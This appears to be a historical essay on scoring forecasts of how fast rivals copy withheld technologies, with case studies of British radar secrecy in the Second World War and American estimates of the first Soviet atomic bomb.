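# How well forecasts of rivals copying a withheld technology have held up

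## What a replication forecast is and how to score one

A replication forecast is an estimate of how long rivals will need to build a technology that its holder keeps from them. Governments have made such estimates about nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and AI companies now make them about their own models. A government that expects to have a weapon to itself for ten years, rather than eighteen months, can put off building defenses against it. In the best-known example, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 (Yusuf, *Predicting Proliferation*, 2009).

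A withheld technology is a working capability whose holder, a state or a company, keeps the design, the product or the means of making it from rivals. Lead time is the time between the holder's first working version and a rival's comparable one. Replication means that a rival reaches a comparable capability by any route. It is aided if the rival had help from espionage, leaks, captured equipment or the holder's own outputs, and independent otherwise. The distinction matters for judging a forecast, since an analyst may assess a rival's laboratories correctly and still get the date wrong because espionage sped up their work.

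### What a holder can keep back

A holder may withhold the fact that the technology works, its design, or the skill, materials and machines needed to make it. Only the first of these secrets is lost all at once, when the holder announces the technology or visibly uses it.

In the autumn of 1945, a group of Chicago scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb said in a statement, printed in Time's *International Heads Up*, that "the greatest secret" about the bomb was that it could be built. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the strategist Brodie took the same view of what Hiroshima revealed. He added that details of the bomb's power also came out, because the United States could not seal off a foreign city from observers. Knowing that a bomb can be built is an existence proof, and it spares rivals the fear that they are spending a fortune on something impossible.

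Announcing a technology does not reveal its design, but outsiders can often work it out. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. The National Security Archive (2025) has published redacted records of this "Nth Country Experiment". The group finished a plutonium design in about three years, and a veteran weapons designer told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. They listed knowing that a bomb could be built among their advantages over the wartime scientists. But all three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use the laboratory's computers.

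Tacit knowledge, the part of a craft that people learn by doing and can hardly write down, is harder to get from a library. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of Livermore in the 1950s. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the older American weapons laboratory, but their first two test devices fizzled, partly because they were trying unfamiliar materials and methods. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and judges that this barely sped up the Pakistani program. Replication can therefore be slow even with outside help. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a program but makes it fail more often, cost more and take longer. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. Copying DNA by the polymerase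 chain reaction once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

Copying a technology also takes materials and machines. The Livermore physicists had a design on paper but no plutonium. A colleague estimated that a country following their plan would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

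A forecaster therefore has to decide which barrier will delay the rival longest, and even insiders misjudge this. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

Once a simple device has been used, there may be almost no barrier left to copying it. Brodie's example is chlorine gas in the First World War, which came in much the same containers that industry had long used. After the enemy had encountered it, they could easily counter it and retaliate in kind. A better aircraft or tank is harder to copy, even for rivals who know its performance and general design, because it is the product of years of engineering.

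### The error ratio

The score is one division:

error ratio = forecast time remaining ÷ actual time remaining

Both times are measured from the date of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio above 1 means the rival was faster than the forecaster expected, and a ratio below 1 means the rival was slower.

In an invented case, a state gets a new sensor working in January 2000. In January 2003 its analysts forecast that a rival will have one in January 2011. The rival has one in January 2005.

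| When the clock starts | Forecast time | Actual time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the forecast, January 2003 | 8 years | 2 years | 4 |
| First working version, January 2000 | 11 years | 5 years | 2.2 |
| Analysts repeat the forecast, July 2004 | 6.5 years | 0.5 years | 13 |

The analysts' forecast is off by six years in every row. Starting the clock at the first working version adds three years to both the top and bottom of the ratio, which always pulls it toward 1. This makes the forecast look better than it was, because those three years had already passed by 2003 and nobody had to predict them. In 2003, the state needed to know whether it had eight more years or two.

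The last row shows the weakness of the measure. The ratio rises sharply as the actual time approaches zero, so when analysts repeat an old forecast just before the event, it scores very badly even though they have only repeated an earlier mistake. A ratio means little without the forecast's date and the error in years.

A forecast given as a range has two ratios, one for each end. If a forecaster said five years and twenty have passed without a rival succeeding, the ratio is at most 0.25 and will keep falling until one does. A forecast of "never" has an infinite ratio once a rival succeeds. The geometric mean is the right average for several forecasts, because ratios of 4 and 0.25 are errors of equal size in opposite directions. Their geometric mean is 1, while their ordinary mean is about 2.1, which would suggest a bias that isn't there.

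The ratio also depends on what counts as "comparable". Walpole (2000), in *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, told the Senate that American intelligence had started to date a new missile threat from the first successful flight test instead of from deployment, because a country with one or two barely tested missiles could already threaten others with them. By Walpole's account, the change made the projected threat a few years earlier, although no country was working any faster. Either milestone works for scoring if the forecast and the outcome use the same one.

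A good ratio also does not prove that the reasoning was good. Walpole said that North Korea demonstrated a booster with intercontinental range roughly when analysts in 1994 had projected it would, but that they had not foreseen the rocket's third stage.

### "Could" and "will"

Once year N arrives, anyone can check a forecast that the rival will have built the technology by then. A forecast that the rival could build it within N years of deciding to is conditional on that decision. If the rival never decides to build it, the forecaster has committed to nothing, and if the rival decides in secret, outsiders don't know when the N years began.

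The *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) is a much-disputed example. The Rumsfeld Commission, nine former officials and experts reporting to the US Congress, unanimously judged that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and that Washington might not know of the decision for several of those years. For Iran, the five years applied "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made," so the forecast doesn't imply a calendar date.

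Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, tried to score the forecast on its fifth anniversary. None of the emerging missile states had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one, and Thielmann called the commission "spectacularly wrong" about its main premise. Yet Thielmann could conclude only tentatively that the commissioners had misjudged these states' intentions, their speed, or both. After a leaked assessment of North Korea's warheads, the Lexington Institute held that the same findings "have stood the test of time remarkably well". The forecast's wording leaves room for both verdicts. Thielmann has the better case on one point, because the commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles that could threaten American territory directly. Saying that a rival has already started in effect supplies a start date, which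 makes a forecast of what the rival could do close to a forecast of what it will do.

British estimates of India's nuclear program include both forms of forecast. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, quotes an October 1965 judgment by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee that India could make a weapon 12 to 18 months after deciding to, and that as far as the committee knew, India had not yet decided. The study rates this an overestimate of India's ability, but expressing the error as a ratio requires choosing a start date. Indian scientists formally resumed work on nuclear devices in 1972 and exploded one in May 1974, which gives about two years. Counting from 1964, when an earlier project began and closed, gives nearly ten. In 1969 the committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next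 five years, a forecast that can be checked from the dates alone. The test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but not very useful.

Analysts have decent reasons for writing "could". Factories are easier to see than intentions, and a planner who fears the worst wants to know the shortest possible warning. In their 1999 estimate, Walpole's colleagues judged both what countries could do and what they were likely to do, and they disagreed more about what was likely. Some of them objected within the estimate itself to the prominence it gave to missiles that countries "could" develop, in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (1999) quoted. A "could" forecast is a sound enough basis for precautions, but we can calculate its error ratio only where later records date the rival's decision, and we have to count the time from that date.

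### What the sample leaves out

We can learn little about a forecaster from one forecast, even if it can be scored cleanly. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) describes a general who puts the chance of victory at seventy percent and then loses. The general may have judged poorly or may have been unlucky. The usual remedy is to score many such judgments together, but the eight cases here are a small, nonrandom sample.

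The failures people remember make nuclear forecasting look less accurate than broader counts do. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* points out that most earlier studies looked at one agency watching one nuclear program and set out to explain an "intelligence failure". Miller (2021) reviewed close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct, with most of the errors in the early years. Intentions are easier to judge correctly than dates, however. Yusuf found that forecasters had suspected every country that eventually built nuclear weapons, but predicted some dates too early and others too late. Overall the bomb spread more slowly than most experts expected, though the Soviet Union built one sooner than forecast. *Long range subjective probability*, an analysis of forecasts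 that experts made in 1988 and 1997, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation over horizons of up to 25 years.

Secrecy leaves another gap in the historical record. A secret that no rival ever copied may still be secret, and histories then omit its long lead time, which makes secrecy look less effective than it is. But rivals also hide their successes, and an undetected copy makes the holder's lead look longer than it was. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

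Many holders also wrote down no forecast, or none with a date. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked in India about start-ups with some $10 million, and told the audience that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us" on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Windows Central (2025) returned to the remark when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, but the remark can't be scored because it gives no time. Older history doesn't help much either. Brodie showed that for most of the nineteenth century governments scarcely tried to keep weapons secret. The German arms maker Krupp, for example, invited foreign artillery experts to watch its new guns on the government's testing ground. Secrecy about new weapons became habitual only in the years before the First World War, so the usable cases all come from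 the last hundred years or so.

### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to all eight cases, from wartime radar to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview: what someone forecast and when, whether they said the rival could copy the technology or would, what happened, whether the rival had help, and why the forecast and the outcome differed. The forecaster may have misread the rival's intentions, misjudged which barrier would hold the rival back, or overlooked a spy. Yusuf's survey suggests that early nuclear forecasters went wrong partly because they focused on technology rather than intent.

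Finally, a forecast's effect depends on what the holder did with the time before rivals copied the technology. A forecast that is years too long does little harm if the holder builds defenses at once anyway, and even an accurate forecast doesn't help a holder who fails to prepare.

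## Radar secrets in the Second World War

Britain held back two radar inventions during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would copy them. Window consisted of metal strips that filled a radar screen with false echoes, and anyone who picked up a strip could cut more. The cavity magnetron, the vacuum tube used in short-wave radar, required a skilled electronics industry to make. German engineers had already thought of the strips before Britain used them, and they recovered a magnetron within days of the first raid that relied on one.

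### Window and Düppel

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates with the pulses and returns a very strong echo for its size. The Würzburg radars that aimed German anti-aircraft guns had a wavelength of about 54 centimeters, so strips about 27 centimeters long would resonate with their pulses.

In *The Hinge of Fate* (1950), Winston Churchill traced the British idea of imitating a bomber's radar echo with metallized paper to 1937, when his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann prompted him to suggest it to a committee on air defense. The experts were doubtful, and nobody tested it until early 1942. The tests showed that a few pounds of the paper gave echoes almost exactly like a bomber's. The paper drifted with the wind while a bomber flew at hundreds of miles an hour, so a radar operator could in principle tell them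 apart, but the few minutes available were hardly enough time to do so.

Bomber crews wanted Window at once. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep it secret at least until there was a defence against it, because German bombers dropping the same strips would blind British radar. Churchill mentions no estimate of how long Germany would need to copy it. Fighter Command hardly needed one to make its case, because the device was so simple.

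Churchill called the heads of both commands together on June 22, 1943. The experts expected Window to cut bomber losses by more than a third. Those present guessed that the Germans had already thought of the device, but judged that Britain would gain more than Germany even if both sides used it, because the German bomber force was shrinking and the British one was growing. They held Window back only until German imitation could no longer hurt the Allied operations in Sicily.

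On the night of July 24, 791 bombers attacked Hamburg. Each dropped a bundle of 2,000 foil strips every minute, according to a 1946 Air Ministry account in TracesOfWar's *Now it can be told*. British listeners heard German ground controllers and pilots arguing furiously over the radio. From January to April that year, Bomber Command had lost about 4 percent of its sorties. Churchill wrote that losses fell to nearly half for some months after Hamburg and never returned to their old level, although the number of German fighters quadrupled. He also credited later countermeasures and tactics, so the foil's share of the long-run improvement is unclear.

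Germany developed the same device without any British material, under the code name Düppel. A timeline in the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations* begins with a conference of professors in January 1942, about the time of the British tests, which discussed how to counter foil. A section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against foil in October 1942, and the test center at Werneuchen reported on its effects in January 1943.

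Churchill learned after the war that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had impounded all papers on a German technician's proposal for such strips and forbidden anyone to mention it. The timeline shows that the subject was still active in 1942, so the ban was either narrower or later than Churchill's account suggests. The timeline has no entries between January 6, 1943 and the Hamburg raid, which would fit a ban, but the list is too short to prove one.

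### Was Britain right to wait?

Fighter Command argued for secrecy on the assumption that using Window would give Germany the idea. Germany already had it by 1942 or early 1943 at the latest. By the June meeting the time remaining was zero, so the error ratio of any forecast made there has no finite value.

Delaying the use of foil could still have made sense. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil* explains that both air forces held back because neither was sure the other knew foil could jam radar. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* likewise says the Germans feared giving the RAF a tool against German radar. Göring therefore had a reason to keep the technique secret as long as Britain did, and Britain's use of foil at Hamburg removed that reason. The British needed to estimate how much damage German bombers could do with foil, rather than how long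 Germany would take to copy it. Those at the June meeting came close to reasoning this way.

It was also right about the damage. German bombers used foil in the winter and spring of 1943–44, but by then, in Churchill's words, "their bombing effort was dying". He concluded that Britain had released Window "at about the right time", though he admitted that people still argued about it. He was defending his own decision, but he fairly pointed out that nobody in the summer of 1943 could be certain how strong the German bomber force was.

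Critics of the delay can point to the aircrew lost. Bomber Command lost 584 aircraft from January to April 1943. Window would have saved about 195 of them if it had cut losses by a third, and about 290 if it had halved them. A heavy bomber carried about seven men, so perhaps 1,400 to 2,000 airmen were killed or captured in those four months because of the delay. The true figure is probably lower, since some bombers had smaller crews and German engineers would have started adapting sooner. Even so, the British bomber force was growing and the German one shrinking before June 1943, which makes the preceding winter and spring the hardest part of the delay to defend.

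Fighter Command had asked for time to find an antidote, but Britain used that time poorly. According to Churchill, countermeasures got the highest priority only after the June meeting, a month before Hamburg and more than a year after the first tests. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) notes that British night fighters' radar had moved from 1.5 meters to 10 centimeters by 1942. This gave them some protection, because strips cut for one wavelength work less well at another. But Britain's main protection in 1943 was the weakness of the German bomber force.

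Germany prepared even less well, although its engineers had been discussing the threat for at least eighteen months. The Werneuchen report had recommended looking into a defense based on the Doppler effect, since a moving aircraft shifts the frequency of its radar echo much more than drifting foil does. Engineers demonstrated such a device, Würzlaus, on August 10, 1943, seventeen days after Hamburg. They could hardly have built it that quickly without earlier work. If Göring's ban did stop the work in between, its main effect was to keep the secret from the people who could have protected German radar.

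### The magnetron over enemy territory

John Randall and Harry Boot built their cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham in early 1940. It was a copper block with hollow chambers, in which electrons circling in a magnetic field gave off powerful radio waves about 10 centimeters long. The laboratory version needed vacuum pumps and a large electromagnet. Engineers at the General Electric Company turned it into a light, sturdy device that first ran on June 29, 1940, according to *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron*, a history from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) recounts that the British hesitated to show the design even to the Americans that autumn because they feared it would reach German intelligence.

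Short waves matter because the width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 10 centimeters, an antenna small enough for a bomber gives a beam narrow enough to pick out a town. The H2S set swept this beam over the ground and drew a map on a screen, so crews could find targets at night, through cloud, and beyond the range of navigation beams from Britain.

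Some of the bombers would crash in Germany, and the magnetron, a block of copper, would survive. In the most successful trial of a self-destruct charge, the explosion blew a ten-foot hole in the side of a Junkers 88, but an expert still worked out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, wanted H2S to use a klystron instead, a fragile glass valve whose principles the Germans were thought to know. But a klystron set could detect a town at only 10 miles, compared with 35 for a magnetron set. Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, recalled in *Continued work on H2S* that the engineers had persuaded Cherwell the klystron would never be adequate. The Secretary of State for Air stopped work on the klystron in July 1942 but did not yet allow the magnetron to be flown over enemy territory.

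American scientists objected too. Lovell, in *The Americans' reaction to the magnetron*, described an unpleasant meeting with a delegation that included the physicists Isidor Rabi and Edward Purcell. They believed the magnetron could win the war and that Germany would use it against the Allies if it got one. They had also failed to make H2S work in the United States, so the risk seemed to them to bring no benefit.

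The H2S team replied with a forecast that the Germans would need two years to develop a centimetric radar once they had a magnetron. It added that the Germans might already be working on one. The team wanted its own equipment to fly, so it had a strong incentive to give a long estimate.

The minister would allow H2S to be used only if the Russians first held the line of the Volga. He may have reasoned that Germany, if it no longer had to fight in the east, would have the time and the engineers to exploit a captured set. A two-year delay helps a country much more if it expects to win within two years. The RAF first used H2S in a raid on Hamburg on January 30, 1943, as the battle of Stalingrad was ending.

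### Scoring the two-year forecast

On the night of February 2, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying H2S near Rotterdam. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) traces the German response through the minutes of a committee that first met on February 22. The committee decided to copy the set part for part, so the capture plainly aided the replication. Bauer considers copying the sensible choice, since a new design would have taken at least a year.

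The forecast depended on a capture, so its clock starts on the night of the crash.

| German milestone | Date | Months after capture | Error ratio for a two-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four copied magnetrons delivered | By May 19, 1943 | 3.5 | 7 |
| First copies of the whole H2S set | June–July 1943 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Test sets of Berlin A, a German redesign | By February 25, 1944 | 13 | 1.9 |
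| Berlin night-fighter radar reaches the front | Early 1945 to April 1945 | 24–26 | 0.9–1.0 |

The H2S team's forecast was about developing a radar, so the Berlin sets are a better test of it than a bench copy. The forecast was almost exactly right for a radar in front-line use, but nearly twice too long for test sets. In test flights, Berlin A performed as well as the direct copies of H2S at half the size. Germany had the knowledge long before it had the radars, and only about 25 of the night-fighter sets saw service.

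Much of the delay came from bombing and shortages, which better engineers wouldn't have solved. In the summer of 1943 the Sanitas Works factory was making ten magnetrons a week. By September bombs had destroyed the workshop, and in December the electronics firm Telefunken could supply only five a month, against a target of 100. Magnets, test equipment and engineers were also short. Bauer blames bombing and the lack of qualified staff, and rejects the idea that the Germans failed to understand the technology. If he is right, the forecast came true partly because of the bombing campaign that H2S was guiding. It's hard to say how far the H2S team had allowed for this in 1942.

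Some of the difficulty, however, was in the skill needed to build the sets. One German copy was far more sensitive than the others. In April 1944 the committee examined a newer British set that had been recovered almost undamaged near Wiesbaden. It gave much better pictures than the earlier British sets, and nobody yet knew why.

Detecting the radar was easier than building it. By May 1943 the German navy had five Naxos receivers, which picked up the magnetron's signals. Naxos entered service that September, seven months after the crash. The two-year forecast didn't cover detection. But suitable crystal detectors were scarce and fragile, and in April 1944 only about thirty Naxos sets for night fighters existed.

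When the British learned of Naxos that spring, they argued for months over whether to give up H2S. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison officer with the radar teams, found that losses in the Naxos period had fallen from 4 to 2 percent of sorties. But the fall coincided with a new display, Fishpond, that let H2S crews see fighters below them, so it doesn't show that Naxos was harmless. In July 1944 the RAF's signals staff recommended keeping H2S off until bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

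Meanwhile the Allies moved to 3-centimeter radar, which gave sharper pictures. In *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron*, Lovell writes that the Americans changed their position in 1943. Their bomber crews needed to see through cloud, so they asked for H2S and then quickly built an excellent 3-centimeter version. Germany captured one of those too, and had nearly finished rebuilding it by March 1944.

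### How secret was the magnetron?

Engineers in the Soviet Union and Japan had also worked on the cavity magnetron. The Museo Edelpro, which catalogs old electronic tubes, reproduces a design by the Soviet engineers Alekseev and Malyarov, and the mechanical engineers' history notes that Yoji Ito developed similar devices independently in Japan. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell discussed a German report from February 1943 on the Rotterdam set, which he had read some sixty years later. The report called the magnetron a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell looked up the Soviet papers and concluded that this was true and that the Leningrad device had matched the British one in frequency and power.

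The IET, a British engineering institution, gives a less dramatic account. It says practical devices based on earlier foreign designs generally produced about 10 watts, and in 1939 nobody had a compact magnetron that could give 10 kilowatts at 10 centimeters and go into mass production. Lovell conceded part of this, saying that sealing a magnetron for use in an aircraft was a different matter from getting one to work on a bench. Britain's secret was mostly the engineering, and a captured set revealed much of it.

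Hackenberg, who wrote the report, told Lovell in the 1970s that Germany had neglected the magnetron because Hitler ordered engineers to stick with the equipment they already had. German industry had stopped its microwave research shortly before the Stirling came down. Britain nearly did the same in 1940, when Lovell's laboratory received orders to put all its staff on existing radar. Its head let the small centimeter group continue only because his deputy persuaded him to. A British forecaster in 1942 could not easily have known that Germany had chosen to stop.

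Lovell, in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, calculated that secrecy had delayed the equipment by "six vital months". He thought the delay made little difference to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids, but led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. From the autumn of 1942, German submarines carried receivers that warned them of the older 1.5-meter search radar, and the magnetron would have let patrol aircraft switch to a wavelength those receivers could not detect. Churchill also wrote that Coastal Command sank fewer submarines that autumn and that shipping losses rose.

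Lovell added that this was "just calculation", and secrecy alone probably doesn't account for all six months. The attempt to build a klystron version took up engineers' time in the first half of 1942, but H2S was also unreliable in its trials that autumn, and by the end of the year factories had made only 50 of the 200 sets ordered. The two bomber squadrons had their aircraft ready around the new year and flew them over Germany on January 30, so the ban on flights over enemy territory kept finished sets on the ground for about a month.

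## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Germany copied the magnetron within months of recovering one from a wreck, but an atomic bomb requires uranium mines, reactors and chemical plants as well as a design. The Americans who forecast the first Soviet bomb therefore argued mostly about Soviet industry. Their forecasts ranged from two years to never. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949, a little over four years later.

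### Three years or twenty

In September 1944, ten months before the first atomic bomb test, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American war research, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on postwar policy for the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they noted that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. Bush had already warned Stimson that if the United States and Britain tried to keep the bomb to themselves, the Soviets might make extraordinary efforts to get their own.

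*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) gave the same figure the following June. Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, wrote it. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years from the day after the first demonstration of a bomb to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. They wrote that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940 and could retrace the American steps even if the United States tried to hide everything. They also rejected cornering the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union had a fifth of the earth's land and would very probably find some.

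Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts three different forecasts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave within three months. In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that it would take the Soviets fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that he thought twenty more likely. He added that if he was wrong, it might take forty or fifty.

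Groves had asked the companies that built his plants, and Houghton (2013) describes their answers in *The Principal Uncertainty*. A DuPont official, whose company had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, said that Soviet mechanics let machinery pound itself to death. On June 1, 1945, company heads spoke to the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on the bomb. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need ten years to build a gas-diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, or at least three if spies gave them everything. Walter Carpenter of DuPont had overseen the plutonium plant at Hanford, which took 27 months to build. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years for a similar plant, even with the basic plans. The committee came away believing that the United States led by three to ten years in production facilities, according to *The Manhattan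 Project*, a history of the program.

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Carpenter's estimate was the relevant one, and it was only slightly too long. Groves heard the same testimony but became more confident that the Soviets would take much longer. In June 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that they could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if the United States had sent them all the blueprints at the end of the war.

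In the first year of peace, several other scientists estimated how long a rival would need to build a bomb. Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, told Congress in October 1945 that it would take six years. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that November that it would take three, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five.

American intelligence analysts first gave a range of dates for the Soviet bomb that were all too late, then came to favor the later ones. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates from October 31, 1946, when analysts at what became the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They gave the subject one paragraph and described such long-range estimates as educated guesswork. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost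 certain that they could not do so before 1951. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter (1948) told President Truman on July 6, 1948 that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence offices of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force had all agreed to the estimate. The CIA repeated it as late as August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb.

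| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3–4 years | 0.6–0.8 |
| Franck committee | June 1945 | 3–4 years after first use | 0.7–1.0 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1.6 |
| Langmuir | November 1945 | 3 years | 0.8 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years | 4.0–5.3 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | about 1.5 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1.1–2.5 |
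| CIA | December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953 | 3.0 or more |
| CIA, earliest date | July 1948 | Mid-1950 | 1.7 |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 4.3 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | 2.2 |

The Franck committee's forecast is counted from Hiroshima, as its members specified, and the others from the dates they were made. Bush and Conant wrote about what the Soviets could do, so it would be fairer to count their forecast from Stalin's decision in 1945 to push for a bomb. That raises their ratio to between about 0.75 and 1.

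In July 1948 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to take another five years to build an atomic bomb, but it took just under fourteen months. The expected wait was more than four times the actual wait, but that ratio depends on the starting date. For the same forecast, it is 1.9 if both waits are measured from August 1945 and about 280 if they are measured from August 24, 1949. The forecast was wrong by three years and ten months in every case.

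Hillenkoetter told Congress in October 1949 that the estimate had been only a few months off. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate's range, which was ten months after the Soviet test. Burr (2009) recounts that the chairman of the atomic energy committee then read out the date the estimate had called "most probable", and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Millikin was right, because the estimate had described mid-1950 as only remotely possible.

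The Air Force's intelligence office had agreed to an estimate of mid-1953, although Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) presents the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right. Some of its officers may have done so. Gordin explains that they leaned toward an early date because the Air Force would deliver American bombs, so a near threat made the service more important.

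### Where the extra years came from

A report the analysts wrote in June 1947 shows the mistake most clearly. Six months earlier, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had told Western intelligence that his plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. Chemists can use calcium that pure to make uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such a large quantity had no non-nuclear use. The analysts calculated that it could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and inferred that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors.

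They then compared this with their figures for Soviet uranium, which came from prewar geological surveys. The known ore could not support a program of that size, so they concluded that the program was going badly. At best, they thought, the Soviets had a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. If the Soviets continued at the American pace, they could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest.

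The January 1950 estimate was only four months late. Steury blames the CIA's errors partly on its use of the American timetable, which made no allowance for spies, German specialists, published information or the knowledge that a bomb would work. Those omissions were real, but the timetable still produced one of the best dates in the series. Gordin points out that no later nuclear state has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, so the American time was a reasonable minimum. The analysts arrived at the later date of 1953 because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium.

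The analysts had some grounds for believing that a shortage of uranium would stop the Soviets. Groves had set out to buy up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, and Gordin puts its share of the known supply at 97 percent. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained more than 50 percent. But a country can use poor ore if it processes enough of it, which Houghton thinks Groves did not understand. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and the shortage only slowed them down.

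In a July 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. He therefore raised the number of bombs the Soviets might own by 1955, but he did not change the expected date of the first bomb. If he expected a late bomb because the Soviets lacked ore, the higher uranium estimate should have brought that date forward.

By the summer of 1949 the analysts had better evidence, but some of it misled them. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained their reasoning in a cover note to the July estimate. A plutonium reactor of the kind both countries were building needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow down neutrons. The CIA had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program but had not heard even a low-grade rumor of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium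 for a bomb before mid-1951.

The Soviets were using graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a 1946 meeting at which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, told Stalin that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Arneson did warn that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. He also mentioned evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant apparently designed to extract plutonium, though he thought they might have built it well before they had anything to extract. The analysts used this to justify keeping mid-1950 as the earliest date, but they did not change the most probable date.

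Groves made a different mistake. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls it mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. To show the size of the task, Groves cited the 12,000 construction drawings for the gas-diffusion plant, but the Soviets did not need such a plant for a plutonium bomb. Gordin, however, credits Groves with identifying the right obstacles, a shortage of uranium and a ruined industry, but says he failed to allow for Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy to pay for the bomb and take whole factories from Eastern Europe without anyone at home being able to object.

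Many Americans thought dictatorship would have the opposite effect. German physicists had failed to build a bomb under the Nazis. In the late 1940s Soviet officials were enforcing the botanist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics, and American scientists feared that physics would be next. Bush found the argument persuasive because he thought regimented scientists were badly suited to unconventional work. In 1944 he had estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years, but in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men* he wrote that opinion now pointed to a longer wait than it had just after the war. The Soviets tested a bomb that same year, and his 1944 estimate proved more accurate.

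Nobody in the CIA's estimating office took Soviet spying into account. Steury found that its analysts still believed in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had confessed to passing secrets to the Soviets. Gordin writes that Groves knew more about the spying than any other forecaster but seems not to have considered it when making his forecast.

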